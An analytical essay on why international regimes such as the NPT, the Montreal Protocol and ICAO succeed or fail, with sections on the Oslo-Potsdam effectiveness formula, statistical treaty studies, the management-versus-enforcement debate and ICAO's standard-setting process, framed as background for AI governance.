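# What Makes International Technology Regimes Effective: Standards, Verification and Review, and How Far the Lessons Apply to AI

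## What it means for an international regime to be effective

An international regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures through which states govern one issue together. The term is broader than "treaty". As the legal scholar Kal Raustiala notes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000), a regime can contain several treaties or none, because it also includes the norms and working practices that shape what governments do. Since the 1940s, states have built regimes for civil aviation, nuclear material, chemical and biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and money laundering.

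Officials now look to these regimes for guidance on artificial intelligence. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account", and that the same standard must apply to AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Officials can learn from this history only if they can tell which regimes worked and why.

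### The regimes

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the treaty sets out the commitments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) independently checks compliance. In these checks, called safeguards, the agency audits accounts of nuclear material, inspects sites and keeps equipment under surveillance.

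The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 each ban a whole class of weapon. The chemical convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The biological convention has no inspectorate, and its parties exchange declarations about their activities instead.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each state regulates its own industries and reports its production and consumption every year to a secretariat in Nairobi. Meetings of the parties review compliance and adjust the commitments. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how states might coordinate solar geoengineering, describes the protocol this way.

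The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes technical standards for international flight under the Chicago Convention of 1944. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats ICAO as a model of shared standards combined with continuous oversight.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is not based on a treaty. Its members agree to apply common standards against money laundering and then examine one another's performance through peer review. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this arrangement among the possible models for AI.

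### The claim and its rivals

One explanation of why some regimes succeed points to five features. States agree on standards precise enough to judge conduct against, and somebody verifies whether they meet them. Each party can see what the others are doing. The parties accept the arrangement as legitimate, and they revise the rules as circumstances change. On this account, success does not come from prohibition or from perfect compliance, which means only that conduct matches the rules.

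Versions of the claim are common in writing on new technologies. *From Particles to Policy* argues that shared metrics and verifiable limits made cooperation possible even between adversaries. Its examples include the nuclear arms control agreements from 1972 onwards, in which Washington and Moscow accepted numerical limits that they could verify through satellites, inspections and data exchanges. But the paper uses a few precedents chosen to illustrate the point, and these cannot show that cooperation would have failed without the metrics.

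*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examined a wider range of agreements, covering technologies with both civilian and military uses in nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, and looked at instances of non-compliance in each. Its lessons include verification and adaptation to technical change, as well as incentives to join and effective enforcement. The paper also observes that international institutions often give powerful states permanent or fixed seats. The findings on incentives, enforcement and seats fit the rival explanations better.

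The most obvious rival explanation is enforcement, in which states comply because they expect to be punished otherwise. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) explains the NPT this way. The number of nuclear-armed states rose from five to nine after the treaty took effect, while models had predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. The paper credits binding inspections, clearly defined control points such as uranium enrichment, and automatic consequences, with violations going to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions without further political negotiation.

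The word "automatic" is hard to accept, because sanctions need a Security Council vote and any of the five permanent members can veto them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, gives a very different account of Iran. It reports that the IAEA's board found the country in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations, and that the system had tolerated ambiguity for more than two decades. If the NPT limited proliferation, swift and certain punishment is unlikely to be the whole reason.

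A more sceptical explanation is that regimes mostly record what states already wanted. Raustiala borrows a distinction from game theory. In a coordination game, everyone gains from having a common rule and nobody gains much by breaking it, as with driving on the right. Most aviation rules are like this, so high compliance needs no special explanation. In a collaboration game, all the players do better if all comply, but each can gain by cheating. Trade is the usual example. The NPT is hard to classify because many of the states it bars from building nuclear weapons were not building them anyway.

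A government may also comply because it fears retaliation from a stronger state, whatever the treaty provides. Raustiala notes that the United States has sometimes used unilateral sanctions to great effect in environmental disputes. Some critics go further and argue that regimes merely reflect who holds power. The political scientist Oran Young accepts only part of this view in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011), a review of some three decades of research. Success does not require a single dominant state, but a coalition of influential states does seem to matter, both to get a regime started and to give it an extra push at critical moments.

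These explanations do not exclude one another, and a prohibition often includes the mechanisms it is contrasted with. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a ban that includes inspection, and the Montreal Protocol is a phase-out that includes reporting and scheduled revision. It is therefore often hard to separate the effect of a ban from the effect of inspection within a single regime. A better test compares regimes with roughly the same ban but different inspection, and the chemical and biological weapons conventions come close to offering that comparison. Interests and verification can also depend on each other. A state may be glad to give up a weapon provided that its neighbours do the same, but it then needs some way of checking that they have.

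### Outputs, outcomes and impact

People who disagree about whether a regime worked are sometimes judging it by different effects. Young distinguishes outputs, which are the regulations and infrastructure that put a regime into practice, from outcomes, which are changes in how the relevant actors behave. Neither guarantees any impact, meaning a reduction in the problem itself. For the ozone regime, the reporting rules and the secretariat are outputs, a fall in the production of ozone-depleting chemicals is an outcome, and a recovering ozone layer is the impact.

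People care about a regime's impact, but impact is slow to appear (the ozone layer takes decades to heal) and many other forces affect it. Raustiala therefore uses a more modest test and calls a rule effective if it leads to observable, desired changes in behaviour. A fuller and more demanding definition is how much a regime reduces the problem that led states to create it, compared with what would have happened without it. Under both definitions, a regime is effective only if it causes the change, whereas states can comply with a rule without the rule having caused their behaviour.

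Countries can comply with a treaty that has little effect, as the whaling treaties show. Raustiala reports that for most of their history, these treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. The quotas changed almost nothing, even though recorded compliance was nearly perfect. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Speed limits, by contrast, seem to have some effect even though most drivers exceed them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of reasonableness in the 1990s, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the opening months. Most of the fast drivers came from out of state, perhaps drawn by the new rule, but the old limit still seems to have been slowing some drivers down.

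### A formula for effectiveness

Young gives a measure that puts this reasoning on a single scale:

$$E = \frac{AP - NR}{CO - NR}$$

AP is actual performance. NR is the no-regime counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the regime. CO is the collective optimum, the result that a perfect regime would have produced. E is the share of the possible improvement that the regime delivered, normally between 0 and 1. Helm and Sprinz (1999) set out the formula in a paper on acid rain, building on earlier work by Arild Underdal. Researchers know it as the Oslo-Potsdam solution, and Young has been one of its main critics.

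Suppose a treaty requires states to cut a pollutant by 50 units. They cut 60, they would have cut nothing without the treaty, and the optimum is a cut of 80. The regime's effectiveness score is then E = (60 − 0) / (80 − 0) = 0.75. The formula does not use the required 50, so if the states had cut only 40, they would have broken the treaty and still scored 0.5.

Now suppose that, as in the whaling case, states comply perfectly with a treaty that requires only what they would have done anyway, here a cut of 5 units. AP and NR are both 5, so the numerator is zero and E = 0 for any optimum above 5.

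Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, whose signatories had to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. Across 25 European countries, including some that never signed, emissions fell by 49 percent. Without the regime, they would have fallen by an estimated 41 percent, already well past the target, and the estimated optimum was a fall of 62 percent. The published score is 0.39 (these rounded figures give 0.38), so the regime achieved something, though much less than compliance or the raw fall in emissions might suggest.

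Countries can get very different scores for similar extra cuts, because the score also depends on how far a country's estimated optimum is from its no-regime level. Britain cut 6 points more than it would have without the regime and scored 0.14, while Russia cut 7 points more and scored 0.86. Britain's estimated optimum was 42 points above its no-regime level, and Russia's was only 8 points above.

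### Why NR and CO are hard to estimate

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a regime. Sulphur emissions in Eastern Europe dropped sharply in the decade after the Helsinki Protocol, but Helm and Sprinz point out that the raw figures are consistent with economic collapse having caused virtually the whole drop. They therefore turned to expert judgment. Teams in ten countries interviewed senior specialists from government, environmental groups and universities, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers with those of one long-standing expert on the regime. For the other fifteen countries, they had only that expert's judgment.

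Small errors in such judgments can change E substantially. If the sulphur optimum stays at 62 percent but the experts' estimate of what would have happened without the regime was off by five points, E would rise to 0.50 if the true figure was 36 percent and fall to 0.19 if it was 46 percent.

The optimum raises a different difficulty, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what is best. One candidate is the level of pollution below which no significant damage occurs, but reaching it may cost more than it is worth. Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which would be good in principle but prohibitively expensive. The treaty's own target is also unsuitable, because governments choose it themselves and an unambitious target would make the regime look more effective than it is.

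Helm and Sprinz defined the optimum (CO) as the set of cuts that minimises the total cost to all countries, counting both the expense of cutting emissions and the damage from those that remain. They had no direct figures for the damage, so they inferred them. They assumed that, without a regime, each country cuts until the next unit of reduction costs as much as the damage it prevents at home. They then used the experts' estimate of NR and known abatement costs to infer how much each country values cleaner air, and added up the damage that each country's emissions do everywhere to find the optimum. Because CO is calculated from NR, an error in NR carries over into CO.

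Young's objections go beyond measurement error. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal respond to them in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003). Young held that treating the no-regime world as one in which every state acts alone assumes the worst case, and so exaggerates what regimes contribute. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal reply that the experts knew how much cooperation already existed and took it into account. Young also objected that the formula leaves out side effects and who gains and who loses, so a regime doing net harm could still score well. On this point they largely concede that other standards exist, but defend theirs as simple enough for others to check. In *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Young maintained that the basic problems with both NR and CO remained unsolved.

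Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argues that the formula does not handle time adequately. The ozone regime grew stronger over the years. UNIDIR's *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019) observes that the weapons treaties have also developed incrementally. A score from one year may therefore be a poor guide to a regime's effectiveness over the next decade.

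The nuclear case, a familiar success story, shows how much E depends on the assumed alternative and optimum. Here the aim is to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, and actual performance is nine. If there would have been 25 without the regime, a figure in the middle of the forecasts, and the best attainable number was the original five, E is 0.8. If the forecasts were too gloomy and there would have been 12, E falls to 0.43. If the optimum is also taken to be zero, E is 0.25. These figures are illustrative, but no inspection record could settle which is right. The forecasts are also an unreliable proxy for NR, because alliances, costs and domestic politics may have held states back independently of the treaty.

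Hovi and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that researchers usually want to know whether a change in the rules made a regime more or less effective. An imprecise NR may be good enough for that, provided the errors before and after the change are about the same size. That assumption is reasonable for one regime followed over time, or for two treaties that deal with similar weapons, but much less so for a comparison between nuclear inspection and aviation standards, where there is no reason to expect the errors to match.

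## What comparisons of many treaties show, and why compliance rates mislead

Researchers can compare many regimes at once to avoid relying on a few hand-picked successes. Two large projects did this for environmental regimes in the early 2000s, and both concluded that regimes often help solve the problems they address. But a 2022 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier statistical studies, found that most treaties outside trade and finance had no measurable effect. These findings conflict partly because the methods differed and partly because states choose which treaties to write and which to join, which complicates all such studies.

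### Two databases of environmental regimes

Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published the results of the Oslo-Seattle Project in 2002. They studied 14 regimes, including those for whaling, the ozone layer and oil pollution at sea. Two, on satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation, were not environmental. Fourteen cases are too few for statistical analysis, so the team split the regimes into components, and into phases before and after major changes, which produced 37 usable cases.

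The team wrote a case study of each regime, which coders then scored. As in the Oslo-Potsdam formula, they compared behaviour with what would have happened without the regime, and results with the best outcome the parties could have achieved collectively. According to Young, regimes changed behaviour in about half of the 37 cases and played a significant part in solving the problem in 35 percent.

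Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn built a second collection, the International Regimes Database, and reported on it in 2006. It covers 23 environmental regimes, which they divided into 92 elements. Experts answered more than 200 questions about each element. For most elements, one expert had a background in political science and the other in law.

The dataset that Young describes as 172 cases contains 172 codings of 92 elements. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) explain in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* that two experts coded 80 of the elements and one expert coded the other 12. Two codings of the same element are not independent cases, so there is less independent evidence than the figure of 172 suggests.

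Where a problem improved slightly or considerably, the coders judged that the regime had a significant or very strong influence 52 percent of the time. This figure leaves out problems that stayed the same or got worse, so it is not a success rate. The coders also did not measure results against a collective optimum. They recorded whether the problem had improved over a period, and then separately judged how much the regime had contributed. A regime that brought a real but small improvement could therefore score well in this database and badly in the Oslo-Seattle Project.

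Both projects depend on expert judgment, and the experts did not always agree. Breitmeier and colleagues compared how the two databases scored the power of "pushers", the states that press for a strong regime. Where the scores for the same regime differed, the International Regimes Database showed the pushers in a stronger position about 70 percent of the time. The findings on whether this power matters also conflict. Regimes with powerful pushers changed behaviour more in the Oslo-Seattle data, but did slightly worse in a first analysis of the International Regimes Database.

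### Features that go with success

The difficulty of the problem makes a large difference, at least at the extremes. The Oslo-Seattle team estimated a 95 percent chance of a significant or major improvement in behaviour when a capable regime dealt with a well-understood problem on which interests mostly aligned. The chance was 11 percent for a weak regime facing a poorly understood problem with sharply conflicting interests. Conflicting interests lowered the chance of improvement less on their own than when combined with uncertainty about the problem.

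Young goes further and argues that a regime's design often matters more than how hard the problem is. States that are generally friendly with one another have done poorly at conserving Atlantic tuna, while Cold War rivals built a successful regime for Antarctica. These examples show that states can sometimes solve hard problems, but two cases cannot establish which factor usually matters more.

For the International Regimes Database, Breitmeier and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things go together after allowing for a third factor. They run from −1 to 1. The averages for four features of a regime were:

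| Feature of the regime | Compliance | Improvement in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deep or dense rules | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding rules | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Management instead of enforcement | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Contribution to knowledge | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Legally binding rules are only weakly associated with higher compliance, and they are associated with less improvement in the problem. Young therefore rejects the common assumption that binding form ensures compliance. One possible explanation is that governments accept demanding rules more readily when the rules are not binding, so binding treaties tend to require less. Breitmeier and colleagues found only weak support for this, because binding rules were not clearly less demanding.

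Much of what successful regimes do falls outside ordinary regulation. Young's examples include setting each year's catch limits in a fishery, running programmes to clean up lakes, and producing research that gives governments a shared understanding of the problem. The Oslo-Seattle data support this, with an average correlation of 0.59 between a regime's contribution to knowledge and changed behaviour, the strongest that Breitmeier and colleagues report for any factor in those data. The direction of cause is less certain, since governments that take a problem seriously may both pay for research and change their behaviour.

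The databases also give a reason to distrust compliance rates. Coders for the International Regimes Database identified 80 instances in which states met or exceeded a regime's requirements. They judged that the regime had a large effect on the states' behavior in 52 of these, but that it was not a major cause in the other 28, about a third. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.79, while average improvement in the problem the regime addressed was 0.63.

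### The 2022 meta-analysis

Steven Hoffman, who works on law and global health, led the 2022 study, which reached much more pessimistic conclusions. In a post for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

The team had published its plan in advance in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016). To be included, a study had to be quantitative, concern countries, discuss an international law and measure that law's effects on health or its social causes. The list of social causes was broad and included armed conflict, trade and the environment. Two reviewers would independently screen each title and abstract, and pairs of reviewers would read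 the full texts and assess the risk of bias. The database searches ran to July 2014.

Studies of carbon emissions and of child labour use different units, so pooling them requires a common scale. The plan was to divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. If a treaty's members emitted 2 units less than non-members and the standard deviation was 10, the effect would be 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

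Poirier and Hoffman say in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that the team converted the results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a treaty is estimated to cut emissions by 2 percent, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, its Z is 2. A study with four times as much data would normally halve the standard error, so the same cut would have a Z of 4. High scores are therefore good evidence that a treaty had some effect, but not that the effect was large.

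Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. The pooled studies showed no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that there may be too little rigorous research on many of these treaties to reveal a benefit. That conclusion is weaker than their title's, because a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't show that the effect is absent.

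The team also looked at four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement showed potential to make treaties more effective. Oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which poses a problem for the view that verification and open information explain why regimes succeed.

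The result on enforcement rests on very few treaties, however. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a news report on the study, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental treaties. None of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had any. If those counts are right, the study's findings on enforcement outside trade and finance come entirely from two environmental agreements. Their other features, or the commitment of the states that negotiated them, could explain the difference. Two treaties are far too few to support Poirier and Hoffman's conclusion that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

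The study also offers little direct evidence on technology. None of its six policy areas is technological, and its security treaties are in a group of 28 that also includes human rights, humanitarian and maritime agreements. The review does not cover the FATF, which has no treaty. For nuclear weapons, statistical studies of the NPT itself are more relevant. The result on oversight also deserves little weight here, because "oversight" can mean anything from a committee that reads national reports to inspectors with access to a chemical plant.

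Some of the study's strangest results concern human rights. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty from 1947 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. If so, comparing members with non-members would make the treaty look harmful even if it had no effect.

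Poirier and Hoffman report the largest effects in studies that measured from signature. Hoffman's post describes much smaller effects after ratification and none after entry into force. The team interprets this to mean that negotiating and signing a treaty influences governments more than the legal obligations do. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, which would produce the same pattern.

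The difference between this study and the two environmental databases is partly one of discipline. Young notes that political scientists who study single regimes in depth tend to find that regimes matter, while economists who model emissions tend to doubt it. Experts who trace how a decision came about can credit a regime even when nearly every country joined. Statistical comparison is harder in that case because there are few non-members to compare with, but it offers some protection against experts' fondness for regimes they have spent years studying.

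### The management school

Most states keep most of their treaty commitments, even though few treaties carry strong penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the leading members of the management school, take this to suggest that penalties are largely irrelevant. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) summarises the school's case and then argues against it.

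The Chayeses argue that states seldom break treaties as a calculated way to exploit others. Sometimes the rule is ambiguous. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, for instance, restricted fortifications on Pacific islands without defining "fortification". Sometimes a government lacks the money or staff to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions change beyond its control. The Chayeses recommend treating the lapse as a shared problem, by settling the disagreement over the rule, providing technical and financial help, and making each party's conduct more visible.

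The Chayeses also saw drawbacks to sanctions. Only major powers can impose them alone, and they work best against weak countries, so other states doubt their legitimacy. Retaliation over a small breach can set off rounds of counter-retaliation that do more harm than the breach did. They argued that transparency can deter cheating without these problems, because a state that expects to be found out expects to gain less. For example, a secret weapons programme loses much of its value if rivals discover it early enough to respond.

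This last argument is not a complete alternative to enforcement. If discovery deters a state because its rivals will respond, then their response is part of the deterrent. Downs and colleagues make this point by drawing on an old article by Fred Iklé, an arms control specialist, about what happens after detection.

### Why high compliance may mean little

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but deny that enforcement is therefore unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same number in both districts. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she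 cannot tell from her count whether rehearsals help.

Governments also choose which rules to negotiate. They rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect everyone to break, and where they cannot or will not punish violations, they may settle for rules that nobody has much reason to violate. Because of this selection problem, high compliance could mean that states keep whatever commitments they make, or that they sign only treaties they find easy to follow.

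To allow for a treaty's difficulty, Downs and colleagues use the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. The Oslo-Potsdam score is instead based on what states actually did. Measuring depth still requires an estimate of what states would have done without the regime, and as a rough substitute they suggest either the situation when the states signed or a continuation of the earlier trend. Both can mislead, and Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will understate the depth of cooperation in fields where little cooperation was possible to begin with.

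### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues use a model to show why deeper treaties should need stronger enforcement. In the model, two trading states each charge a tariff of 100 percent if they have no treaty. This is a collaboration game in Raustiala's sense, since both gain from mutual cuts but each is tempted to cheat. If one state cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a number of periods, during which both lose the treaty's benefits.

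A state has no reason to cheat as long as the punishment costs at least as much as cheating gains. For a tariff cut of size x and a punishment lasting n periods, the condition is:

$$T(x) \le B(x)\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^n)$$

T is the extra amount a state gains by cheating for one period. B is the benefit it gets from each period in which both states keep the treaty. The discount factor, δ, makes future benefits count for less than present ones. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. The sum in brackets is then 0.95 for one period of punishment, 1.85 for two, and 19 for a punishment that never ends.

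In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, from 100 to 95, needs a punishment of two periods. By the condition above, the gain from cheating must be worth between 0.95 and 1.85 periods of treaty benefits. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only 37.19 percent, to about 63. At that depth, cheating is worth as much as 19 periods of benefits. Any deeper treaty would fail because no punishment in the model is severe enough to deter cheating.

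The limit exists because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Under the approximate payoffs in the paper's appendix, the gain from cheating grows with the square of the tariff cut, while the benefits at first grow only in proportion to it. Raising the cut from 5 to 10 percent quadruples the gain from cheating but at best roughly doubles the benefits.

The figure of 37.19 depends on the payoffs and discount factor that Downs and colleagues chose, so we can't infer anything about real tariffs from it. But the general lesson applies wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Retaliation by a trading partner, a threat to withdraw cooperation on another issue, or a domestic court could punish a violator without a world government. The violator must lose at least what it gained, whether that is more or less than the harm it did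 to others.

The model also assumes that the other state notices cheating after one period. If detection takes two periods, the cheater collects its gain twice before any punishment starts, and even permanent punishment, the heaviest penalty, can deter only cheating worth about 9 periods of treaty benefits, compared with 19 before. Inspection and enforcement therefore complement each other in this model, and neither can make up for a complete lack of the other.

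The management school's advice is sound for coordination games, which need no punishment, and nearly sound for shallow treaties like the 5 percent cut. Downs and colleagues object to extending it to treaties that require much more.

### Evidence from arms, trade and the environment

The early nuclear arms agreements fit the argument. Downs and colleagues point out that they required little, although *From Particles to Policy* counts them among the successes of verifiable limits. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. It also let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. The second agreement, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides could comply with these limits while carrying out much of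 what they had already planned.

Later agreements are harder to explain this way. The treaty on intermediate-range forces abolished a whole class of missiles, and START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such deep agreements exist, but add that they may be shallower than they look, because the baseline is past Soviet behaviour and the Soviet system was disappearing. This may be right about START, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed the missile treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. If every deep treaty without enforcement is reinterpreted as shallow, no evidence could count against the theory.

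Trade is the best example Downs and colleagues have of enforcement growing along with depth. Under the GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also set up the WTO, in which rulings and retaliation take effect unless every member objects. European Union member states similarly gave the European Court of Justice more power to monitor and punish violations as their commitments deepened. Downs and colleagues believe that the deeper trade rules would have been impossible without stronger enforcement. These events are consistent with that view, but governments might also have accepted both deeper rules and stronger enforcement because they already trusted one another more.

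Records of violations are useful because selection distorts them less than compliance rates. Shallow treaties that suit everyone produce few violations, so violations come disproportionately from treaties that give states a reason to cheat. Some violations are plainly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty let its parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Neither vague treaty wording nor a shortage of administrative capacity explains underreporting a ship's size. Under the GATT, too, violations such as export subsidies and import quotas mostly occurred because governments gave in to domestic industries that wanted protection.

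These cases refute the claim that violations are almost always innocent. But Downs and colleagues say they chose them as prominent counterexamples, so the cases do not show how often violations are deliberate. Downs and colleagues also suggest that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They still favour enforcement, partly because policymakers know how to apply it, whereas nobody knows how to produce helpful changes in prices or ideas on demand.

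Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions about the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues, writing in 1996, cite economists who thought it mostly recorded cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals that countries were willing to make anyway. Young, writing in 2011, counts it among the clearest successes and says its commitments began shallow and became deep. Both descriptions could be accurate at different dates.

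The number of participating states also matters. Because joining is voluntary, negotiators tend to weaken the terms until every important state can accept them. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Action Plan against marine pollution, whose negotiators reached consensus by abandoning any meaningful limits on dumping. Pollution then increased. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states might achieve more by setting stricter rules and enforcing them. Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums have weaker effects. But a small group cannot solve a problem that outsiders keep causing. Young also notes that some shallow regimes deepen over time, though nobody has established when to expect this.

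### What would separate the two explanations

The most direct test would compare treaties of equal depth but different enforcement. If enforcement matters mainly for deep treaties, compliance should fall as rules get deeper unless penalties rise too. In the International Regimes Database, compliance was higher where rules were deeper and denser, and regimes that relied on management did about as well as those that relied on enforcement. The 2006 study of the database concluded that neither the management school nor the enforcement school could explain this pattern. Incentives, institutional design, the rule of law and legitimacy all seemed to matter more.

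This result is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which deep rules always produce more cheating. It is weaker evidence against the selection argument itself, because states may accept deep rules only when they trust each other or expect enough informal pressure to make everyone comply. In either case, deep rules would coincide with high compliance. A convincing test would need states that took on deep commitments for reasons unrelated to their willingness to keep them, and such cases are rare.

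Researchers can also follow the same states before and after they join a treaty. One example concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which commits states to avoid restrictions on payments for trade and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that states which accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. Jana von Stein replied that these states had already differed from the others, so the treaty had mostly screened for states that would comply rather than constrained them.

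*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) argued in reply that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and affect their behavior after they join, so evidence of the first does not rule out the second. Selection bias, as Simmons and Hopkins use the term, can come from differences that researchers observe, such as a country's wealth, and from those that they cannot, such as a government's private intentions. They agreed that the problem was real, but objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the data and could give the wrong answer even with unlimited observations. By their estimate, selection bias explained little of the gap between von Stein's results and the earlier ones.

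Changes within a single regime also provide evidence, and both schools cite the same example. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea. The rules had little effect, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships would no longer carry it in their oil tanks and pump it out dirty. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found almost perfect compliance, even though the equipment was expensive and took up cargo space.

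The management school credits transparency, since an inspector in port can see a tank far more easily than anyone can trace an oil slick to a ship. Downs and colleagues credit enforcement, because ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The regime changed its standard, its inspections and its penalties together, so we cannot tell from the improvement alone how much each contributed. Better evidence would come from ports that inspected tankers equally well but differed in how readily they detained them.

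## Technical standards and audits in civil aviation

Like the tanker regime, civil aviation combines standards, inspections and penalties, but different bodies supply them. ICAO writes the standards and audits how well states apply them, but it cannot ground aircraft. Most penalties come from the United States and the European Union, which can restrict or bar a country's airlines. This split makes each part's contribution a little easier to see.

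### From proposal to national law

In March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared with 239 people on board. No international standard required airlines to track their aircraft over the ocean, and searchers had little idea where to look. The tracking standard that followed shows how ICAO makes rules.

Proposals for standards come from several sources, including accident investigation reports, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Panels and working groups of experts from governments and industry then work out their details. After flight 370 disappeared, ICAO called a special meeting in May 2014. Expert groups then developed a proposal, which a conference of member states backed in February 2015.

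A draft standard then goes to the Air Navigation Commission, the main technical adviser to ICAO's governing Council. States nominate the commissioners, but according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, the commissioners act as independent experts and do not represent any state or region. The commission asks member states and international organisations for comments and revises the text. Its final recommendation includes an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*.

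The Council, which has 36 member states, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, according to the Polish Civil Aviation Authority's outline of the process. Under the Chicago Convention, the standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval, so ICAO does not have to wait for 193 separate ratifications. But each government must still write the standard into national law to bind its airlines. The Council adopted the tracking standard in November 2015, and it applied from November 2018. The European Union put a tracking requirement into its operating rules in December 2015 and gave airlines until December 2018 to comply.

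Adoption took about 20 months from the disappearance, close to the two years that ICAO gives as typical. Putting a standard into practice can take much longer. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* describes a proposal to require states to provide air traffic flow management, which matches the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle. States received the draft for comment in 2025, and the target date for applying it is November 2030.

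### Standards, recommended practices and the right to differ

The tracking rules contain both a standard and a recommended practice. Airlines must automatically track passenger aircraft heavier than 45.5 tonnes at least every 15 minutes over the ocean, where air traffic controllers receive positions less often than that. ICAO only recommends extending this tracking to aircraft above 27 tonnes and to flights over land.

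ICAO calls a specification a standard when it considers uniform application necessary for the safety or regularity of international flights, and states agree to conform to it. A recommended practice is a specification that ICAO considers desirable, and states promise only to try to follow it. ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, nearly all of them in the 19 technical annexes to the convention.

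A state can lawfully depart even from a standard, provided it discloses the difference. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately. When the Council amends a standard, states that do not intend to change their own rules to match have 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members, so that foreign airlines and regulators can find out what the state does instead. Article 38 does not require states to report departures from recommended practices, but ICAO invites them to do so.

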